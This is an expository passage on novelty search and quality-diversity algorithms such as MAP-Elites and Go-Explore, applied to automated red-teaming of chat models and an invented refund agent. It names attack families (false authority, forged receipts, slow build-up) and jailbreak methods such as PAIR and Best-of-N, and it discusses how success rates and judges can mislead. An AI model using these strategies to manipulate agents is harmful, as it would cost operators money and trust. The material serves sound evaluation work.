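Novelty search also does not improve a solution once it has found one. If two robots finish in the same place, it does not favor the faster one. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) identifies this inability to exploit rewards as a limitation of the method. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it.

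### Choosing a descriptor

Every descriptor treats some different behaviours as the same. Lehman and Stanley tested how this affects novelty search by laying grids of different sizes over the hard maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Performance barely changed except on the coarsest grids. With only 16 squares, the search took an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as without a grid. Only four of the 960 runs, which covered 24 grid sizes, failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations.

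Merging distant positions did much more harm. When the researchers used the robot's objective score as its descriptor, all positions equally far from the goal counted as the same behaviour. A robot on the correct route could then score low on novelty because others had reached a dead end at the same distance from the goal. Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, which was still more than objective-based search did.

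Lehman and Stanley also tried a much more detailed descriptor, made up of 400 numbers that recorded the robot's position at 200 points during its run. This let the search count many more variations of the same route as new, but its performance did not fall significantly. They suggest that NEAT helped because it starts with small networks, so the search tends to find simple, regular behaviour before chaotic behaviour.

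Kistemaker and Whiteson found that irrelevant detail in the behaviour descriptor can severely harm novelty search. Their task was to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. Each candidate also contained three other points that had no effect on success. When the descriptor included only the relevant point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. When it included all four, 29 of 70 runs failed even after two million evaluations, because moving an irrelevant point counted as new behaviour.

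They also showed that the size of the behaviour space matters less than which behaviours the descriptor merges. Because the grid is symmetrical, a point above the diagonal from start to goal is as likely to lead to the goal as its mirror image below. Treating each such pair as one behaviour cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding the grid along the other diagonal gave a space of the same size, but it merged the goal with the starting corner, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

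To explain this, Kistemaker and Whiteson define a candidate's potential as the probability that it will have a descendant with a given score after a given number of mutations. A descriptor can safely treat two candidates as the same if their probabilities match for every score and number of mutations. If it treats candidates as the same when their probabilities differ, the search may discard a stepping stone because the descriptor doesn't distinguish it from a dead end.

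This suggests another reason the 400-number descriptor did little harm. In the hard maze, a robot's positions at different times were closely related, so recording more of them added little. In the medium maze they were less closely related, and a descriptor with only the final position beat one with eight positions. But a third, star-shaped maze gave the opposite result. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that its narrow corridors made the robot's whole route important, which they had not predicted.

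Their theory is hard to use because calculating a candidate's potential requires knowing the scores of its possible descendants. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. Experimenters using novelty search still have to know which differences between behaviours matter, even though they don't have to know which behaviours are better.

The distance measure can also be a problem. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) note that novelty search usually assumes that straight-line distance between descriptors is meaningful. They expect that assumption to become less reliable as researchers apply novelty search to more complex behaviour.

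### Bringing the objective back

These limitations led many researchers to combine novelty with an objective. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, write as

F(x) = w f(x) + (1 − w) ρ(x),

where f is the objective and w, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. They argue that ignoring the objective altogether is often too restrictive in practice, because candidates with the same descriptor can perform very differently.

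Gomes and colleagues report that methods combining novelty with the objective can find solutions faster and more consistently than novelty alone when the behaviour space is vast, with fairly little loss of variety. But Lehman and Stanley describe Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while adding the objective gave more exact solutions. This difference would make sense if the objective helps mainly by keeping the search away from irrelevant regions, since the enclosed maze had few of them.

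A rival approach keeps the objective but splits it into parts. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) used lexicase selection, which puts the partial objectives in a random order each time it chooses a parent. It keeps the candidates that do best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or every objective has been used.

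Suppose three candidates are scored on two objectives. A scores 5 and 5, B scores 9 and 0, and C scores 0 and 8. Selecting by total score always picks A, which has 10. Lexicase selection picks B when it considers the first objective first, and C when it considers the second objective first. B and C can therefore both have offspring despite their lower totals. A has none, so lexicase selection changes which candidates survive without protecting all of them.

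Boldi and colleagues divided a deceptive maze into blocks and measured the robot's progress towards the goal separately in each. Lexicase selection solved the maze with these partial objectives but not with a single objective. It also reached the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid of behaviours. In a second task, a chess knight had to visit every square of the board exactly once. Lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites when it used 16 or 64 partial objectives.

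The results show that a search can escape deception without measuring novelty, at least on these tasks. The study, which averaged ten runs per method, did not include novelty search, so it does not show that lexicase selection is better. Dividing the maze by location also gives the search much of the information that a location descriptor would. But dividing the robot's run into periods of time worked about as well on the deceptive maze and requires less knowledge of the task. Either way, the experimenter needs a score that has meaningful parts, and a judge's single rating of a whole conversation has none.

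### When novelty should help

Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for problems where the objective is misleading, the task limits what candidates can do, and behaviour can be described intuitively. The two invented refund agents show how these conditions interact.

For agent X, the objective led the search towards false-authority attacks and away from the slow build-up that would have produced a refund. If the descriptor records an attack's family and version, there are only 15 possible behaviours, so a search that tries a new one with each query will find the refund within 15 queries.

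The objective worked for agent Y, so a tester who needed only one failure would gain little from novelty. One who wanted to find all three working families could still benefit, because the same 15 queries would cover them. Novelty can therefore help against narrowing even when the objective is not misleading.

Both results depend on a short list of behaviours. If the descriptor measured wording instead, the search could spend all 60 queries on new phrasings of false authority, like the robot wandering outside the maze. Recording only the agent's actions would keep the list short, but might group together attempts that the search needs to distinguish. If agent X takes no action in response to the first three versions of the slow build-up, they all count as the same behaviour. The second and third then add no novelty, so the search may discard them, even though it needs them to reach the refund.

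## Combining an objective with diversity

Hybrid methods use both an objective and novelty so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. They differ mainly in which candidates compete on score: all of them, only those that behave alike, or only those that reach the same point in a task.

### When every candidate competes on score

Suppose a search on agent X, the invented refund agent, uses a weighted sum to choose among three candidates, with weight w on the score and 1 − w on novelty. Both run from 0 to 10.

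| Candidate | Score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded false authority | 5 | 0 |
| Slow build-up, version 3 | 0 | 4 |
| A string of nonsense | 0 | 8 |

The search should keep the slow build-up, because it is two edits away from getting a refund. But no value of w gives it the highest total. The false-authority attack has the highest total when w is above about 0.62, and the nonsense does when w is lower. The nonsense becomes less novel as the search collects more of it, but only slowly, because there is so much of it.

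Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018) describe two general problems with adding objectives together in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*. Very different candidates can have the same total, so the search treats them as equally good. One term can also outweigh the rest, so the search has to satisfy it first, even if finding a good solution means going through candidates that score badly on that term.

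Treating score and novelty as two separate objectives removes the need for a weight. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, and the search keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the example, it keeps the false-authority attack and the nonsense but drops the slow build-up, which has the same score as the nonsense and less novelty. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, point out that both hybrids still compare scores across the whole population, so they focus on improving quality in whichever region already scores highest.

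Another option is to set a minimum requirement and choose among the candidates that meet it by novelty. The objective then serves only as a filter, but a poorly chosen requirement can still exclude useful candidates. A minimum score of 1 would exclude the slow build-up along with the nonsense. Requiring an intelligible message about an order would exclude only the nonsense and leave the slow build-up as the most novel candidate. The tester therefore needs some idea of what a stepping stone looks like before setting the requirement.

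Shahrzad and colleagues compared four of these designs on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put any list of a given length in order. The aim is to use as few steps and as few layers of simultaneous steps as possible. The problem is deceptive because a network may have to get larger, or sort fewer lists correctly, before it improves.

The first method minimised a single score, 10,000m + 100l + c, where m is the number of mistakes, l the number of layers and c the number of comparators (compare-and-swap steps). A correct but oversized network with 90 layers and 90 comparators scores 9,090, so it beats a compact one with 5 layers, 9 comparators and a single mistake, which scores 10,509. The second method treated the three quantities as separate objectives, which preserved variety but also kept useless networks, such as those with only one layer. The third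 method mixed the objectives slightly, so that a network could no longer survive by doing well on one and badly on the others. The fourth added novelty by selecting the best fifth of the population on these mixed objectives and breeding from the more novel half of that group.

Each method ran with a population of 1,000 for 1,000 generations, ten times at each of 12 network sizes. All 480 runs found networks that sorted correctly, and every method found the best possible network at the smallest size. The methods differed more on larger networks, where the single score did worst and the mixed objectives with novelty did best, although the novelty step made a significant difference mainly above 11 inputs. Preliminary tests of novelty without the mixing showed no comparable benefit. On this problem, novelty helped once the objectives had removed candidates that were different but useless.

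### Competing only with similar candidates

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition compares each candidate only with its 15 nearest neighbours by descriptor. One objective rewards outperforming those neighbours, and the other rewards being far from them. The best possible crawling robot may be slower than a galloping one, but if it beats 14 neighbouring crawlers, it can do as well on the first objective as a galloper that beats 14 neighbouring gallopers.

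The search still ranks similar candidates by score, so a dip in score within one family remains a problem. Version 3 of the slow build-up scores lower than versions 1 and 2, so only its novelty can keep it in the search. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, add that the neighbours may not be similar early in a run, when the search has few candidates. The search also compares these local results across the whole population, so it gives less attention to a region where candidates beat their neighbours by a small margin.

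Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, fixes the boundaries in advance. The experimenter divides the possible descriptors into cells, and each cell keeps only its best candidate, called an elite. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the general aim of quality-diversity search as finding, for every descriptor value z, the candidate x that has the highest score f(x) among those with descriptor d(x) = z. MAP-Elites approximates this with a short loop:

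```
generate some random candidates; keep the best one in each cell
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = a randomly chosen elite
    child  = a modified copy of parent
    cell   = the cell that matches child's descriptor
    if cell is empty, or child scores higher than its elite:
        store child in cell
return all the elites
```

The parent and child can belong to different cells. Suppose a grid has three cells, for attacks of one, two and three messages, and contains attacks A, B and C. Suppose also that no edit to C improves its score while keeping it at three messages.

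| Step | One message | Two messages | Three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A scores 5 | B scores 2 | C scores 3 |
| Add a message to A, giving D | A scores 5 | D scores 4 | C scores 3 |
| Add a message to D, giving E | A scores 5 | D scores 4 | E scores 10 |

A hill climber starting from A would have rejected D for scoring lower than its parent. In the grid, D only has to score higher than B. D then becomes the parent of E, which replaces C. A search confined to three-message attacks would have stayed at C.

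The objective can still mislead inside a cell, as it did in the grid with one cell per attack family. If B had scored 5 instead of 2, the grid would have rejected D and lost that route to E.

Mouret and Clune looked for this kind of movement between cells in an experiment on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel display. The grid sorted the networks by their connection cost and by how modular they were. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but when the researchers traced the full ancestry of four elites, the lineages passed through many different regions of the grid.

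Mouret and Clune also compared MAP-Elites with an objective-driven evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, giving each the same number of evaluations in 20 runs. MAP-Elites found the best single network and filled the most cells. They called their data preliminary, and the objective-driven algorithm was a fairly weak baseline because it had no mechanism for preserving variety on a problem they describe as deceptive. Novelty search with local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling, so combining novelty with an objective does not guarantee variety.

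Someone also has to choose the grid's dimensions. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty with MAP-Elites, especially when there are many features or no clear limits on their values. Six features with ten levels each produce a million cells. An empty cell also doesn't show that no candidate belongs there, because the search may have failed to produce one.

Pugh and colleagues distinguish descriptors by how well they align with the objective. A robot's final position in an enclosed maze is well aligned, while the number of legs on a walking robot is poorly aligned because changing the number doesn't by itself produce better walking. An experimenter may still want robots with different numbers of legs, but on a sufficiently deceptive problem, a grid based only on the number of legs may never find the best walkers. They propose using more than one descriptor in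 the same run, so that one can guide the search while another records the variety the experimenter wants.

### Storing a state and returning to it

MAP-Elites modifies a candidate and runs it again from the beginning. This is wasteful in a long task, where a small change near the start can prevent the candidate from getting back to the interesting part. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, developed Go-Explore to avoid this problem. It stores the states it has reached, along with the actions that led to each one, and groups similar states into cells. It then repeats four steps:

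1. Choose a stored cell, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to its state, either by restoring a saved copy of the simulator or by using a trained policy to get there.
3. Explore from that point, for example by taking random actions.
4. Store any new cells, and replace the route to a known cell if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

When Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on Atari video games, each exploration lasted up to 100 actions. A new cell enters the archive whatever its score, so the search can keep expanding without rewards. The score still decides which route to a known cell is kept, which can be a mistake if the cell leaves out important information. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player needs keys to open doors. If cells recorded only the player's position, a higher-scoring route that had used up its key could replace one that still had it. Ecoffet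 and colleagues included the keys in their more detailed cells. They also note that in games with negative rewards, such as *Skiing*, the highest-scoring stored state may lead inevitably to later losses.

The choice of cells greatly affected the scores. With cells based on shrunken images of the screen, the final trained players averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, about four times the previous best result. With cells based on the room, position, level and keys, they averaged 1,731,645. Some of this increase came from a better rule for choosing which cells to revisit, which the more detailed cells made possible.

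A simulated robot arm provides a cleaner test of the value of returning to states already discovered. The arm received a reward only for picking up an object and putting it on a particular shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames of simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried an algorithm that used the same cells as Go-Explore and earned a bonus for visiting unfamiliar ones, but it found no reward either, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore reliably found ways to reach all four shelves. Rewarding novelty was therefore not enough on this task, and the evidence suggests that the algorithm failed because it had difficulty getting back to states it had discovered, such as holding the object.

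Optimizing for score became useful again once Go-Explore had found a route. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train players on the stored routes, so that the players could cope with random disturbances. Average scores rose in seven of the 11 games the researchers examined most closely and fell in three, even though the test conditions were harder. The researchers attribute the gains partly to this phase being better at making small improvements in reward and partly to its access to routes from ten separate explorations.

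### When an archive provably helps

In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied a simple version of MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, with one cell for each possible number of ones. The algorithm copies a random elite and flips each bit with a small probability, usually about 1/n. They proved that, whatever the objective, it takes an average of at most about n² log n tries to fill every cell, ignoring constant factors.

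This solves the trap from the earlier example, where the score falls with each extra 1 until the string is all ones. A string can fill an empty cell however low its score, and the all-ones string is the only one that fits in the last cell. For the 20-bit version, their proof shows that the average number of tries is at most about 8,000 when each bit flips with probability 1/20, compared with about half a million for guessing without repeats.

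The guarantee depends on the descriptor matching the problem. Bossek and Sudholt note that it disappears if the meaning of a few bits is reversed in the objective but not in the descriptor. It also weakens if the cells are too coarse. Suppose the five-bit trap has three cells, for strings with 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 ones. Once the middle cell contains a string with two ones, which scores 2, the search rejects strings with three ones, which score only 1. If the last cell is still empty, a search that flips one bit at a time can then no longer reach it, because getting from two ones to four takes two flips.

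Filling a grid also takes unnecessary time on easier problems. If the score counts the ones in a string of n bits, a search that follows the score with a single candidate finds the best string in about n log n tries. MAP-Elites needs about n² log n tries to fill its grid, roughly n times as many, because it keeps choosing parents from cells far from where it is making progress. If the tester wants only one solution, objective-driven search is clearly better here.

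Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, asked when MAP-Elites finds a better single solution than an objective-driven algorithm. They gave both algorithms the same mutation rule, number of random starting candidates and maximum population size. The only difference was that a new candidate competed with the elite in its cell in MAP-Elites, and with the worst candidate in the whole population in the objective-driven algorithm.

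One of their problems is like placing inspectors in towns. Suppose 33 towns in the west each have a road to all 57 towns in the east, making 1,881 roads. A planner can put inspectors in 33 towns, where each inspector covers every road into their town, and wants to cover as many roads as possible. Choosing all the western towns covers every road. Choosing 33 eastern towns covers only 1,089, and swapping one of them for a western town reduces the total to 1,081. The planner must swap at least ten towns at once to cover more than 1,089.

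MAP-Elites avoids this trap by keeping the best selection of each size. It can find the empty selection, then a good selection of one town, then of two, and so on. More generally, Qian and colleagues consider problems where adding an item never lowers the score and brings diminishing returns. If the limit is k items, adding the right one always closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current score and the best possible score. After k such additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is below 1/e, or about 37%. MAP-Elites therefore reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, in an average of about n²(log n + k) tries. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better percentage for this whole class of problems.

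By contrast, they proved that on some problems like the one with the towns, the average number of tries the objective-driven algorithm needs to do much better than half the optimum grows exponentially. But the proof relies on a very rare kind of run, in which one random starting candidate is already in the trap, all the others break the size limit, and the search then fills its population with copies of the trapped one. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with n, but the time needed to escape grows faster still. With the proportions in the towns example, the bound is not useful until there are more than about 200 million towns. The proof does not show that a typical run gets stuck, and an experimenter could restart one that did.

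The theorem also assumes that its descriptor, the number of chosen items, leads step by step from an easy starting point to a good solution. It covers only the best score and gives no guarantee about how many different solutions the search will find.

### Counting failures in software

Software testing is closer to red teaming, and a crash or a slow program is easier to count than a harmful reply. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 30 programs that AI systems had evolved from human-written ones for tasks such as scheduling database transactions. The evolved programs had the highest scores on their benchmarks. The researchers looked for valid workloads on which an evolved program did worse than the original, by crashing, using far more time or memory, or giving a worse answer.

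Their tool uses MAP-Elites with a descriptor based on how often each line of the evolved program runs. Each cell keeps the workload with the biggest gap between the two programs. A language model proposes new workloads, and a separate search looks for each kind of weakness.

The tool found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 involved time, 11 involved memory, seven were crashes or invalid results, and six were worse answers. One evolved program for balancing load across processors assigned work in batches of 20, but drew each batch from a list that could contain fewer than 20 entries. It crashed on a workload with eight entries, which the original program handled correctly because it made one assignment at a time.

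Zhou and colleagues gave their tool and four alternatives six hours each and averaged the results over five runs. One alternative followed the objective directly, always modifying the workload that had produced the biggest gap so far. The others were random testing, a standard property-testing library, and a single language-model agent instructed to look for all four kinds of weakness.

The difference was smallest for crashes, which simple mutation and the single agent sometimes found. On transaction scheduling, the tool found up to 12 distinct time weaknesses, while no alternative found more than three on any task. None of the alternatives found a workload that produced a worse answer. Zhou and colleagues explain that such failures often require a particular combination of settings, and that changing only one may not make the answer worse. Combining two promising changes can also hide the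 problem, so the size of the gap is a poor guide for the search.

This is good evidence for the whole tool but weaker evidence for MAP-Elites, because the objective-driven alternative also lacked the language model and the separate searches, either of which could account for much of the difference. Splitting the search clearly mattered, since a single agent found only one kind of weakness on each of two tasks where the separate searches found three. After finding one crash, the single agent tended to produce more like it, the same narrowing that occurred with agent Y.

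The way the researchers counted weaknesses may also favour their tool. They counted two failures of the same kind as distinct if different functions dominated the program's execution pattern, and they used the same line counts to define the cells. A search that spreads across execution patterns will naturally do well on a count based on those patterns.

Their comparison of descriptors is more informative about how to build an archive. Measuring the difference between workloads by their settings was misleading, because workloads with very different settings could trigger the same fault and workloads with similar settings could trigger different ones. Recording how often each line ran exposed the most distinct weaknesses, ahead of recording which parts of the program ran. Many faults came from code that worked when it ran a few times but became a problem when a workload made the program repeat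 it thousands of times.

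## How to tell that a search missed a failure

The results of a search include only the failures it found, so to learn what it missed, a tester has to compare them with something else, such as the results of another search or a set of faults planted in advance. The comparison is fair only if every method gets the same number of queries and the measure doesn't favour one of them from the start.

### What the usual measures count

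| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks, or of test cases, that the judge counts as successful | Many successes may be one attack reworded, and extra tries per test case raise the rate |
| Coverage | Share of grid cells that contain any candidate | Every candidate may be harmless |
| Harmful cells | Number of cells whose best candidate scores above a harm threshold | Several cells may reflect one weakness |
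| Quality-diversity score | Sum of the best scores in all filled cells | Many mediocre candidates can outweigh a few serious ones |
| Mean embedding distance | Average distance between attacks, after a model turns each text into a list of numbers | Two very different groups can score higher than five moderately different ones |
| Distinct failures | Number of failures left after merging duplicates | The result depends on the rule for merging |

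*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much extra tries can distort the attack success rate. It re-examines a published result in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival on 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

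They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used the same requests but different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from the number of tries.

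Grid measures can be just as misleading. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites against chat models with a grid of 625 cells and a harm score from 0 to 1. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells but found nothing above the harm threshold of 0.5. On GPT-OSS-20B, it filled 36% and found 146 harmful cells. The quality-diversity score was still higher on GPT-5-Mini, at 213.2 against 165.8, because it sums the scores of all filled cells, including hundreds of harmless responses that scored just under 0.5.

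The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines a prompt using the target's responses. PAIR filled 63% of the grid, far more than MAP-Elites, but found only half as many harmful cells.

Mean embedding distance doesn't measure how many families of attacks a search found. Suppose one search finds ten attacks, five from each of two families, with a distance of 1 between families and 0 within them. The mean over all 45 pairs is 25/45, or 0.56. Another search finds two attacks from each of five families, with a distance of 0.5 between families and 0 within them. Its mean is 20/45, or 0.44, although it found more than twice as many families.

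Some precautions make the distance more useful. Tava measures it separately for each harmful request, so that variety among the requests isn't counted as variety among the attacks, and divides the result by the same measurement for the untrained attacker. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. Tava added a second version of the measure that compares only attacks of similar length.

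### Running the objective-driven search again

Suppose a tester tries both kinds of search on a third invented refund agent, and novelty search finds two families of attacks that the objective-driven search missed. This doesn't yet show that novelty helped, because both searches involve chance and another run of the objective-driven search might have found the same two families. The tester needs to compare novelty search with several objective-driven runs that use the same total number of queries.

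| Search | Queries | Families that produced a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven, run 1 | 300 | False authority, disguised text |
| Objective-driven, run 2 | 300 | False authority, forged receipts |
| Objective-driven, run 3 | 300 | Disguised text, flattery |
| Novelty, three runs combined | 900 | False authority, forged receipts, slow build-up |

Compared with run 1 alone, novelty search adds forged receipts and slow build-up. But run 2 also found forged receipts, so the fair calculation removes everything that any objective-driven run found:

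{false authority, forged receipts, slow build-up} − {false authority, disguised text, forged receipts, flattery} = {slow build-up}

Slow build-up was the only family that novelty search found and the objective-driven runs missed. Novelty search missed disguised text and flattery, which the objective-driven runs found, so the objective-driven runs found four families and novelty search found three. A tester might still want to use both methods, because together they found five.

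Even novelty search's apparent advantage in finding slow build-up could be luck. If each of the three objective-driven runs had a 30% chance of finding this failure, all three would miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). To check, the tester would have to repeat the whole 900-query comparison. If novelty search found slow build-up in nine of ten repeats and objective-driven search found it in only one, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

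Rare failures make luck more important. Suppose a family of attacks works once per 1,000 queries on average, whichever method chooses the queries. The chance that a 300-query search misses it is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

With 900 queries, the chance of missing the family is still 41%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring it down to 5%. If the agent has ten such families and a tester runs the same 300-query search twice, the chance that the first run misses a given family and the second finds it is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 19%. On average, the second run finds about two families that the first missed, even though the method is the same.

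These figures assume that each query is an independent try. If a search uses most of its 300 queries to reword one attack, it tests far fewer distinct attacks and is more likely to miss a failure.

Published results vary a lot between runs. Over three runs of MAP-Elites on each model, Munshi and colleagues found an average of 146 harmful cells on Mistral Large 3 and 128 on Llama 4 Maverick, with standard deviations of 77 and 84. With only one run on each model, they could easily have found more harmful cells on Llama 4 Maverick. Beutel and colleagues trained three copies of an attacker with a curiosity reward, and their success rates averaged 69% with a reported spread of 42 percentage points.

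Repeated runs also need different starting points. The search on agent X had no randomness, so repeating it from the same three openings would fail every time. If it instead started from one of the 15 versions at random and restarted after every five queries, each start would have a 20% chance of success, because versions 3, 4 and 5 of slow build-up all lead to the refund. Twelve starts fit into the 60-query budget, so the search would have a 93% chance of finding the refund (1 − 0.8¹²).

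Restarts would therefore solve a problem that seemed to call for novelty search, but only if the tester can write the later versions from scratch. If the tester can write only the first version of each family, no number of restarts will help, and any refund that novelty search finds can be credited to it.

### When two failures are different

Comparing sets of families requires a rule for deciding which attacks belong together. In the maze experiments, the descriptor was where the robot stopped, so two robots counted as different only if their behaviour differed. Many red-teaming studies describe the prompt instead. Munshi and colleagues call their grid behavioural, but its two dimensions are how indirect a prompt's request is and how much authority it claims, not what the model did in response.

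A grid like this will count one weakness many times if attackers can exploit it with many wordings. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells were harmful. Munshi and colleagues count these as 370 distinct niches of vulnerability, but they also describe the whole map as a single region of failure. This result could mean that the model has hundreds of separate weaknesses or that it complies with almost anything.

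Embeddings have a similar problem. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that increasing the distance between attacks doesn't necessarily produce different attack styles or kinds of harm. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks from their curiosity-trained attacker were diverse by their measure but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

For agents, what happened is often easier to describe. *ASPIRE* (2026) sorts confirmed failures by their consequence, such as an unauthorised payment or stolen credentials, as well as by the injection method and the place where the agent read the injected text. It summarises variety with the Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories:

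D = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of failures in category k. A search that finds one failure in each of three families scores 0.67. One that finds 54 failures in one family and three in each of the others scores only 0.19, although it found the same three families. The index measures how evenly the failures are spread, so a tester should report the number of categories as well.

A more direct test is to fix one failure and retry the others. If a fix for false authority also stops forged receipts, the two attacks probably exploited the same weakness. The tester also has to check that the agent still pays legitimate refunds, because an agent that refuses every refund would stop both attacks even if they exploited different weaknesses.

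As Pugh and colleagues suggested, a search can use one descriptor to guide it and another to record its results. For agent X, a tester could guide the search by the stage of the conversation, then count failures by what the agent did.

Using separate descriptors also makes comparisons fairer. In the study by Munshi and colleagues, half of MAP-Elites' edits were designed to move a prompt along one of the grid's two dimensions, while PAIR was not designed to fill the grid. With 15,000 queries each on Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites found 370 harmful cells and PAIR found 291. This is good evidence that MAP-Elites fills that grid better, but much weaker evidence that it finds more weaknesses.

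Beutel and colleagues saw the same effect with two trained attackers. Each scored higher than the other on the kind of variety it was rewarded for, slightly for overall variety (0.15 against 0.14) and by more for variety of style (0.48 against 0.38). A fairer comparison would use a descriptor that none of the methods optimised for, chosen before the tester saw any results.

### When the judge is wrong

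All these counts also depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the attack success rate a tester can expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. They warn that these error rates can differ between attack methods, partly because strange prompts may draw strange responses.

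Suppose objective-driven search and novelty search both succeed on 10% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of the successes from each. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of objective-driven search's failed attempts and 15% of novelty search's, which are odder. The measured success rates will be 10.8% and 22.5%, so novelty search will look about twice as effective even though the two are equally effective.

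Repeated tries make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 such responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Four other automated judges did little better than chance at separating real harm from false alarms. Judges probably do better in ordinary use, because this sample left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify.

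The study also compared attack methods, including Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

An archive can also collect false alarms. If no real attack exists for a cell, the search may fill it with a harmless response that the judge wrongly classified as a failure. A finer grid has more cells where this can happen. Objective-driven search can exploit the judge too, but its false alarms are more likely to resemble one another. A more varied set of false alarms can look like broad coverage.

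Luck can also inflate a recorded score. Flageat and Cully (2023) explain in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that MAP-Elites tends to keep candidates that happened to do well in a single test, since only a higher score can replace them. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated hopping robot that had an excellent recorded score but fell over after a few hops when the researchers replayed it.

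A candidate can also be in the wrong cell because it behaved unusually when the search tested it. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) uses the term "illusory archive" for a grid with this problem. The remedy is to retest every stored candidate and build a corrected grid from the typical results. Flageat and Cully retest each one 512 times, which is practical for simulated robots but usually too slow for an agent that takes minutes to finish a task.

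Retesting removes luck, but the judge may make the same mistake every time. Using several judges doesn't reliably solve this, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. The researchers got more reliable results by collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

People can also check the final results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* proposes a less laborious approach, in which experts audit a sample to estimate the false-alarm rate. It also reports how often each failure recurs in independent trials.

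### Checking a search against known failures

Repeating a search can't reveal a failure that every run missed, but people may find it. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69%, while human red-teamers in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed a working attack in 31% of the scenarios. This holds even though more than 500 people took part, but showing that people are more efficient would require a comparison at equal effort.

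Another way is to plant faults and check whether the search finds them. Software developers do this in mutation testing, by making small changes that break a program and checking whether their tests detect them. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, applied the idea to an airline's customer-service agent, planting seven faults one at a time, such as removing the agent's cancellation tool or making it always transfer customers to a human.

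Yadav compared 50 hand-written test tasks with 90 scenarios that a language model had generated from the agent's policy. The generated scenarios covered each of 30 requirements with an ordinary case, an unusual case and a difficult but legitimate case. A set counted as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. The generated set detected one of the seven faults, and the hand-written set detected none.

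The overall pass rate was largely why the fault went undetected. Only three of the hand-written tasks both needed the cancellation tool and passed before Yadav removed it. Losing all three would lower the pass rate by only 3/50, or six points, so the fault could not reach the ten-point threshold by itself. All three did fail, but the agent happened to do better on other tasks, and the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27.

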